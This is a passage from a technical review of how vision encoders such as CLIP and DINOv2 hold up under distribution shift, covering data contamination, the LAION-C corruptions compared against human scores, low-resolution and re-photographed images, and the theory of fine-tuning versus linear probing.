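Later work mostly supports the result on captions. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2, with both trained using the same architecture and the same 10 million images. Linear probes on the two encoders performed similarly on both general and robustness benchmarks.

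### Mixing web sources

If diverse training data improves robustness, combining several web sources should produce a more robust model than any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with captioned images from six sources, including Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION), Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on 5 to 15 million images from each source.

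No pretraining source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line.

A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images had robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source, so mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. The same was true when using all 30 million images, and varying the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave the same robustness as training one model on both. This offers a way to predict the effect of adding a new source without training on the combined data.

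Nguyen and colleagues reproduce this behaviour in a simplified model with two classes. The training images define a direction θ that separates the classes, and the classifier learns a noisy version of it. The ordinary and shifted test sets have their own best directions, θ₁ and θ₂, and their own ratios of signal to noise, ρ₁ and ρ₂. In a space with many dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ [ cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ ] / [ cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ ] · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy),

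where cos(θ₁, θ) is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The number of training images and the details of the algorithm affect both accuracies equally and cancel out. What remains is how closely the training images resemble each test set, and how noisy the test sets are.

Suppose the two test sets are equally noisy and their directions are 60° apart. Source A points the same way as the ordinary test set, and source B points halfway between the two test sets.

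| Training images | Angle to ordinary test | Angle to shifted test | Slope | Shifted accuracy when ordinary accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0° | 60° | 0.50 | 66.3% |
| Equal mix of A and B | 15° | 45° | 0.73 | 73.1% |
| Source B | 30° | 30° | 1.00 | 80.0% |

The mixture's direction lies between those of its two sources, so its slope does too. On this account, variety alone does not help, and a source helps only if it resembles the shifted images. The experiments are consistent with this, although they covered only small CLIP models. A mixture can still be sensible when the shift is not known in advance, because the best source for sketches may be a poor one for household objects.

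### Amount and variety, tested after fine-tuning

The experiments so far mostly used models zero-shot. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, asked which properties of the pretraining images still matter after a network is fine-tuned. They pretrained several architectures on chosen sets of labelled images, fine-tuned them to recognise animals in images from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on cameras not in the training set. In this task, networks pretrained on ImageNet are known to be more accurate on new cameras than networks without pretraining that do equally well on the training cameras.

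The amount of pretraining data mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining. Pretraining on 25,000 clearly improved robustness, even though the fine-tuning set was about five times larger. Adding more pretraining images improved it further.

Most kinds of variety had no visible effect:

- Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though the task contained only animals.
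- With the total fixed at 60,000 images, it made no difference whether they came from many classes or from fewer classes with more pictures each.
- Drawing each broad class from a third as many subclasses, for example fewer breeds of dog, changed nothing.
- Photographs from iNaturalist did no better than ImageNet's, despite being much closer to the task.

Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 coarser ones lowered robustness slightly, but a network pretrained with only five broad classes was still clearly more robust than one without pretraining.

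Ramanujan and colleagues also pretrained models on synthetic images. Fractal patterns helped, but much less than the same number of photographs. Images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, worked as well as real photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at around a million.

The amount of pretraining data mattered here, although earlier experiments found that dataset size does not move a model off its line. Those experiments shrank a model's only training set, while these kept the fine-tuning set the same and changed only the pretraining. The benefit of more pretraining data also seems to stop growing at some point, since OpenAI's CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million images, ended up on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million.

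These results come mainly from one task and may not carry over to others. On a satellite-image dataset, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch did not separate into two lines. The cameras and most of the pretraining sources produced photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about drawings, where CLIP's advantage was greatest.

### Removing near-duplicates of the test images

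A simpler explanation for CLIP's high scores on drawings is that its training set contained the test images, or pictures very like them. Both ImageNet-Sketch and CLIP's training set came from the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION also rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches with no close match in the training set to as much as 69% on sketches with a duplicate there.

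To find out how much this mattered, the team removed the similar images and trained again. They started with a version of LAION that had been deduplicated to 200 million images, and measured similarity as the cosine between two images' embeddings in an existing CLIP model.

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
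3. Add ImageNet's own training images, so that the nearest match is exactly as close as it is for an ImageNet model.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the result.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this procedure removed 8.3 million pretraining images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its lead. For ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each test set of photographs, it removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy barely changed.

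The experiment rules out near-duplicates as the main explanation. It does not show that CLIP can recognise drawings without having trained on any, because it removed only the training images closest to the test images. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats, chairs and aeroplanes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted this limitation. They did not try to remove every sketch, partly because it was unclear whether some images, such as a photo of a tattooed arm, should count as sketches.

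### Removing a whole kind of image

A year later, much of the same team tried this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish duplicates of particular test images from domain contamination, where the training data contains images of the same kind as the test set. They studied photographs and "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art.

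One of the researchers first sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. The main criterion was texture. An image that kept the fine texture of real surfaces counted as a photograph, even with a watermark or a fake background, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

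The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and ran them over the 200 million LAION images. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as photographs in a validation set were photographs, and did the same for renditions. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers missed more than half of the true members of each group. About 64% of LAION was assigned to neither group. The rest formed two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions.

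The same classifiers detected renditions in the 2023 experiment's training set, even after images similar to any of six test sets had been removed. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. DomainNet is a collection of about 345 classes in several styles, and 111 of 1,000 images from its "real" photographs were renditions. The team made cleaned versions of all these test sets.

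Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch, all with the same fairly small vision transformer (ViT-B/32). The main comparison used training sets of equal size, with and without renditions. The scores below are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| 57 million training images | Photographs (cleaned) | Renditions (cleaned) | Renditions (original tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
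| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 40.5% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% | 41.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. The random sample did nearly as well on renditions, although only about 8–14% of its images were clearly renditions, so a model can do well on them without a training set dominated by them. The last two columns also show that stray photographs in the original tests had inflated the photographs-only model's accuracy by about four points.

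The loss in accuracy did not shrink as the training set grew. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the photographs-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on an equally large random sample, at training set sizes from 4 million to 57 million images.

Photographs still helped. When the team added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models with a larger set needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best proportion is uncertain because the paper's text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per photograph. Equal numbers fall within both ranges.

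### Exposure or generalization

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new kinds of image. On this reading, if a model has trained on millions of sketches, a high score on a test set of sketches is no more surprising than a high score on photographs. Recognising a known object in an unfamiliar style would be as unsolved for CLIP as it was for ImageNet classifiers. This reading also makes the earlier finding that the training images were responsible more specific, since the property that mattered for renditions was that the training set contained renditions.

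On the other reading, the measurements are correct, but exposure is a legitimate route to robustness. Training on drawings is a sensible way to get a model that can classify them, and captions make this practical on a large scale because nobody has to label the drawings by class. In the experiment, training on the extra renditions also reduced performance on photographs only slightly.

Another result supports this second reading. On the photographs of ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION images, so exposure to drawings cannot explain CLIP's advantage on new photographs. That advantage may still not be generalization in a strong sense, because LAION-Natural probably contains many photographs with odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms, which nobody filtered out. The comparison also has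 the bias that Shi and colleagues identified, because it uses ImageNet as the ordinary test set.

The two readings also overlap more than the word "illusion" suggests. Random guessing would score at most 0.5% on these rendition tests, so a model that scores 17.8% has transferred a fair amount of what it learned from photographs. The readings lead to different predictions for kinds of images that are rare or absent on the web, such as the output of a new medical scanner. If exposure explains most of the robustness, high scores on ImageNet-Sketch give little reason to expect good results on such images.

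The evidence is limited to one small architecture, at most 57 million images, and a single pair of image types. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets because the gap was steady between 4 and 57 million images. That expectation is reasonable but untested. They also did not control which objects appeared in each set. If some objects are common in drawings but rare in photographs, a model trained on photographs would fail to recognize them for reasons unrelated to style.

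### Styles absent from training

Follow-up experiments have tested partial exposure. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on mostly photographic images and added selected styles from DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They distinguish domain generalization from compositional generalization. Domain generalization is recognising objects in a style absent from training. Compositional generalization is recognising a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style, such as a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of test classes.

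| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, but no DomainNet sketches, closed about 43% of the gap between the photographs-only model and the fully exposed one. So variety helps a model with a style it has not trained on, which one would not expect from either the simple theory of mixing or a strict exposure account. Some of this may be because clip art and paintings resemble sketches. Certain styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly hurt.

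Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched, and so favoured those classes when choosing among all the DomainNet classes. Adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers removed this problem and raised accuracy to 36.9%. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches after the closest matches were removed from its training data but millions of other drawings remained. Kempf and colleagues suggest compositional generalization as a possible reason the scores stayed high in that experiment.

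A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised about half of the new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. Removing the style word from the captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on those other classes stayed near zero. Doodles also shared fewer features and important neurons with other styles. The model seems to have learned to recognise doodles as a separate skill, so what it learned about an object from photographs did not carry over.

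The same study gives some evidence that captions may matter. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also became more robust as the styles became more varied, but the CLIP models consistently did better. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the cause. The difference from the earlier results remains unexplained.

Retraining a large model without each image style is impractical, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an already trained CLIP model forget some styles. They continued its training on general captioned images while also training its encoder to make DomainNet pictures indistinguishable from random noise. The resulting model's accuracy was 45.5% on sketches and 0.3% on doodles, compared with 57.2% and 8.2% for a model that had the same extra training but no forgetting. Accuracy was also lower on DomainNet's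 photographs (73.3% compared with 80.7%) and about three points lower on ImageNet, so the method damages the model more generally and is a rough substitute for retraining without those images.

Even when similar images are in the training set, the model may not have learned much from them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied CLIP-based models fine-tuned on some styles and tested on others. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in LAION-400M, but its similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how closely the original CLIP model had matched the test image with the text of its correct class. Accuracy was almost zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched. Some link is expected, because CLIP uses the same match to classify images, but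 the result also shows that fine-tuning on other styles had mostly failed to teach the models what they had not learned in pretraining.

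## Tests with altered, rendered and re-photographed images

An easier way to look for causes is to change the test images and not the model. If a classifier recognises a photograph of a dog but fails on a blurred copy, the blur caused the failure, because nothing else in the picture changed. The experimenter can also add blur in steps to find the point where accuracy starts to fall.

### ImageNet-C

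For several years the standard test of this kind was ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They altered ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths. The usual score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet. For each corruption c,

CE(c) = (model's error rates, summed over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed the same way),

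and the final score is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. The DINOv3 probe's 19.6 means that it made, on average, about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet.

When ImageNet-C appeared, most classifiers had been trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so heavy noise and fog were new to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web images. They searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This is the same problem of domain contamination that arises with drawings. In their tests of recent models, average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% and fell little as the corruptions grew stronger.

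### LAION-C and the comparison with people

LAION-C is their replacement. It uses six distortions that the team designed to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** slides parts of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short strokes, each in the average colour of its area.
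- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

The team applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gives 131,040 test images. They set the top intensity so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess, which gives 6.25% accuracy.

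Li and colleagues offer three arguments that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. Their search of LAION-400M is the weakest, because it shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are common there but not that LAION-C's are absent, and similar images, such as photo mosaics and glitch art, exist online. They also note that models score much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C cut down to the same 16 classes. But the team chose the distortion intensities to make the test hard, which partly explains the low scores, and a very blurred photograph can be hard to classify even if blur is familiar.

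The better argument measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the feature space of a CLIP encoder. With μ the average features of a set and Σ their covariance matrix, the Fréchet Inception Distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This fits the claim that LAION-C is further out of distribution, though making an ordinary corruption more severe would probably increase the distance too.

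To measure how hard the images are for people, the team tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students gave 11,400 answers in total. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six students saw each distortion. The "best person" in the table is a composite of the best scorer on each distortion.

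The team tested 58 vision models. The table gives accuracy for some of them and for two multimodal chatbots, averaged over the five intensities. The first five models listed were trained on ImageNet's labels.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Luminance | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 53.4% | 81.0% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02-L | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 40.6% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
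| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI), fine-tuned | 52.6% | 68.2% | 49.8% | 22.4% | 55.4% | 98.6% | 57.8% |
| BEiT v2-L | 52.4% | 63.2% | 44.8% | 43.8% | 11.8% | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 54.2% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 38.1% | 60.9% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
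| Average person | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 53.1% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The table supports this, but the lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shape and sticker distortions, where EVA-02-L averages 70.2% and the best person 46.5%. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, the best person is slightly ahead, with 64.0% to the model's 63.3%.

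Two of those three distortions hide the object. The stickers cover about 66% of it at the lowest intensity and about 92% at the highest. A model that still identifies the object is probably relying on the background, as Li and colleagues suspect, which would be a weakness if the object appeared somewhere unusual. They also suggest that pretraining a model to fill in hidden patches could help. That seems at best a partial explanation, since BEiT v2 was pretrained this way and does well on stickers but barely better than chance on shapes.

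The models also make different mistakes from people. The team measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a model are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 58% of images (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they in fact agree on 75%, κ is 0.40. That is about as high as κ went between people and any of the models.

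GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to the best human overall. When they got a sticker image wrong, they usually named something shown on one of the stickers. Both models are from 2024 and several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current multimodal models would perform.

To test whether the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, the team fine-tuned a large CLIP model on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the images do contain enough information. The 30-point gain also shows how much exposure to a distortion can raise accuracy, which is the reason for distrusting ImageNet-C.

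ImageNet-C still has some use for comparing models, though. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, its rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that roughly 83% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests.

### Low resolution

Working cameras rarely produce mosaics or glitches, but surveillance and satellite images are often low-resolution. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 image encoders from ten families of image-text models zero-shot on 15 datasets. They shrank each image to as little as 16 × 16 pixels, then enlarged it to the size the model expects. The table shows average accuracy for three encoders of about the same size.

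| Image side, in pixels | EVA-CLIP B/16 | MetaCLIP B/16 | OpenCLIP B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 69.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| 128 | 68.8% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| 32 | 53.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| 16 | 28.1% | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes as image resolution falls to 128 pixels, drops slightly at 64 and drops sharply below 32. Many of the errors remain sensible, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle.

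Among the 66 encoders, larger ones generally kept more of their accuracy. The quality of the training images mattered more than their number. Models trained on DataComp-1B (1.4 billion image-text pairs) generally kept more accuracy than models trained on LAION-2B (2.4 billion), and SigLIP, which was trained on 10 billion, did worse than the best models in either group. These comparisons use finished models, so other differences between them could also have contributed. Encoders built for larger input images were less robust, probably because a 16-pixel image has to be stretched more to reach the input size.

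Pathak and colleagues also found a trap in retained accuracy. An early model called ALBEF scored 2.7% on a test with about 100 types of aircraft, and 1% at 16 pixels. It therefore "retained" 37% of its accuracy, among the highest figures on that dataset, although it was guessing. Their correction multiplies retained accuracy by

1 − e^(−200·E²),

where E is the model's ordinary accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. For ALBEF, E is 0.017, the factor is about 0.06, and the 37% becomes about 2%. For a model well above chance, the factor is close to 1.

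Sharpening the small images with a super-resolution program before classifying them lowered EVA-CLIP's accuracy at 16 pixels from 25.0% to between 8.8% and 20.9%, and all five programs tested reduced it. (The 25.0% baseline differs from the table's because the images were prepared differently.) Adding small trainable components to the frozen encoder raised accuracy from 28.1% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on full-size images by 0.6 points.

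### Everyday edits

Liu and colleagues used milder versions of the ImageNet-C corruptions. They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 zero-shot and DINOv2 ViT-g/14 with a linear probe, and averaged accuracy over a range of strengths for each corruption. The table gives the points of accuracy lost on ImageNet and on Food101, a dataset of food photographs.

| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
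|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression (quality 30–70) | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

Common edits to compression, brightness and contrast lower scores by less than five points. Blur and frost lower them more. DINOv2's scores usually drop less than CLIP's in these tests, but DINOv2 is almost four times as large and has the advantage of a trained probe.

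For a fairer comparison, the team measured how far the embeddings move, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions of an image. The radius runs from 0, if the edits change nothing, to 1. With networks of the same size, DINOv2's embeddings moved less than CLIP's under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but more under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108), so neither training method is more robust in general. Across the nine edits, a larger radius went with a larger loss of accuracy, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. Measuring the radius needs no labels, so someone with unlabelled images can use it as a simple warning sign that accuracy may drop.

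An encoder can have a small radius and still have low accuracy. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only to keep the embeddings of edited and unedited images close together, the radius for JPEG compression fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16% because the encoder no longer distinguished between images. Adding a second term, which kept the new embeddings close to the original encoder's, brought accuracy back to 68.0% with a radius of 0.06.

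### Photographing the same picture again

Editing a finished image in software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, or reproduce everything that happens to light between the lamp and the sensor. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) therefore displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with a camera. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs in 200 classes.

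A screen gives off its own light, which reduces the effect of the lamps. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed printed pictures under six lighting arrangements. The table gives their results for both sets. "Manual" is the average over 27 fixed camera settings, including some very dark and very bright ones.

| Model | Original | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, manual | Print, auto exposure | Print, manual |
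|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-H | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 score almost the same on the original pictures, but they are 17 points apart on the prints photographed with auto exposure, where both score far below their usual level. The large pretrained encoders are clearly better than the ResNet-50, but none has solved this problem.

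On the screen images, auto exposure was worse for some models than the average of the manual settings. Camera makers tune auto exposure for human eyes, and a bright screen in a dark room may also confuse it, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary scenes. The follow-up study photographed each print at all 27 settings and kept the photograph on which the model was most confident. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6% to 43.3% and DINOv2-g's from 62.8% to 82.9%, with no change to either network. Some of the chosen photographs were so dark or bright that people would struggle to make them out.

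In the 2024 study, Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on digital corruptions helps with real ones. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a small set of pictures in several ways. Adding two strong digital augmentation methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on re-photographed images from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the original training pictures with re-photographed ones, without digital distortions, raised accuracy on re-photographed images from 49.6% to 55.8%. The test used only one network and a small training set, but the results fit the weak link between constructed and natural robustness that Taori and colleagues found across many models.

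Digital corruptions are more useful for predicting which individual pictures will fail. The 20% of images that Wei and colleagues rated riskiest this way contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Choosing images by the model's confidence on the original captured 58% and 36% of the failures, respectively. Giving each image the score of another image from the same class made the predictions little better than chance, so they depend on the particular picture. Even with each image's own score, the method was close to chance under the harshest print conditions.

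### Scenes from a game engine

Rendering lets the experimenter change things that editing and re-photographing cannot, such as which side of an object the camera sees. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) uses Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to render 3D models of animals and objects with varied backgrounds, sizes, textures, poses and lighting.

Rendering lets researchers change the ground under a polar bear from snow to grass while keeping the bear's pose and size the same, which was not possible with the wildlife photographs in CounterAnimal. But a model may fail on a rendered image because the fur looks wrong, so the useful comparison is between two rendered scenes, not between a rendered scene and a photograph.

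### From a test score to accuracy in use

All of these tests measure accuracy given a certain kind of damage. Accuracy in use also depends on how often the damage occurs:

accuracy in use = sum over conditions of (share of images in that condition × accuracy in that condition).

If every image arrived either at full size or at 16 pixels, the overall accuracy of EVA-CLIP from the resolution test would depend on the share of 16-pixel images. With 1% at 16 pixels, accuracy would be 69.2%, hardly below the 69.6% for full-size images. With half at 16 pixels, it would be about 49%, even though the encoder and its test scores are the same in both cases.

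The shares can also decide which encoder is better. OpenCLIP beats EVA-CLIP by 0.8 points on full-size images and loses by 3.3 points at 16 pixels, so EVA-CLIP is the better choice only if more than about a fifth of the images are tiny. Averaging a benchmark's scores over its intensities also sets these shares, usually by giving each intensity equal weight. A hospital or a camera operator cannot tell from the altered images whether that weighting resembles their own pictures.

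## What fine-tuning does to robustness: experiments and theory

Many users fine-tune a pretrained encoder on labelled images from their own task. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical result for one of OpenAI's largest CLIP models. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the model's ImageNet score from 76.6% zero-shot to 86.2%, but lowered its average score on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Fine-tuned encoders can still be more robust than networks without pretraining, as Ramanujan and colleagues found with wildlife-camera images, but they lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

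### How training steps distort the features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the loss with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. An input x is a list of d numbers. The encoder is a matrix B that turns it into k features, where k is much smaller than d. The head, or final layer, is a list of k weights v, and the network's prediction is

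f(x) = vᵀBx.

Pretraining supplies a good matrix B₀, but the head is new, so its weights start at zero or at random values. A linear probe trains only v. Fine-tuning trains v and B together. If the network minimises squared error on training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the gradient for the encoder is

−2 · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · v xᵢᵀ.

Every term contains a training input xᵢ. If a direction u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, and no training step changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that the training inputs cover. The same head has to work with both the changed and unchanged features, so as it adjusts to the changed ones, it becomes a poor fit for the others.

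In a small invented example, each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the correct answer is their sum. The encoder's single feature already equals that sum, so the ideal head multiplies it by 1. The only training input is (1, 0) and the shifted test input is (0, 1), so the correct answer is 1 for both.

| Method | Head at start | Head at end | Feature at end | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
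|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 1.82 | 0.55x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1.82 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |

To get these numbers, let b be the coefficient of x₁ in the feature. Each small step changes v in proportion to b and b in proportion to v, so b² − v² stays constant. Starting from b = 1 and v = 0, training ends where vb = 1 and b² − v² = 1, which gives b = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The head never reaches 1 during training, so stopping early would not help.

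The general theorem puts a floor under the error of a fine-tuned network on shifted data, at every moment of training:

√(shifted error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

- φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal head v\*, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|.
- ε is the error of the pretrained features, and w is the list of weights that gives the correct answer directly from x.
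- θ is the largest angle between the directions the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data.
- σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted inputs' second-moment matrix. It is above zero only if those inputs extend in every direction.

With perfect features (ε = 0) and a badly placed head, the lower bound on fine-tuning's error on shifted data is above zero, while a linear probe reaches zero error. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's. On data from the training distribution, fine-tuning does better when the features are slightly wrong for the task, because it can correct them and a probe cannot.

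The proof covers a linear network and shifted inputs that extend well outside the training directions. With poor features, the −ε term can make the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. So the theory predicts a disadvantage for fine-tuning only when the features are good and the shift is large.

### Ten shifts and a simple remedy

Kumar and colleagues tested this on six training sets and ten shifted test sets. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and, for the other training sets, ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining. The theory suggests a remedy, training the head alone first and then fine-tuning the whole network, and the table also gives results for it.

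| Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average of six sets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted, average of ten sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
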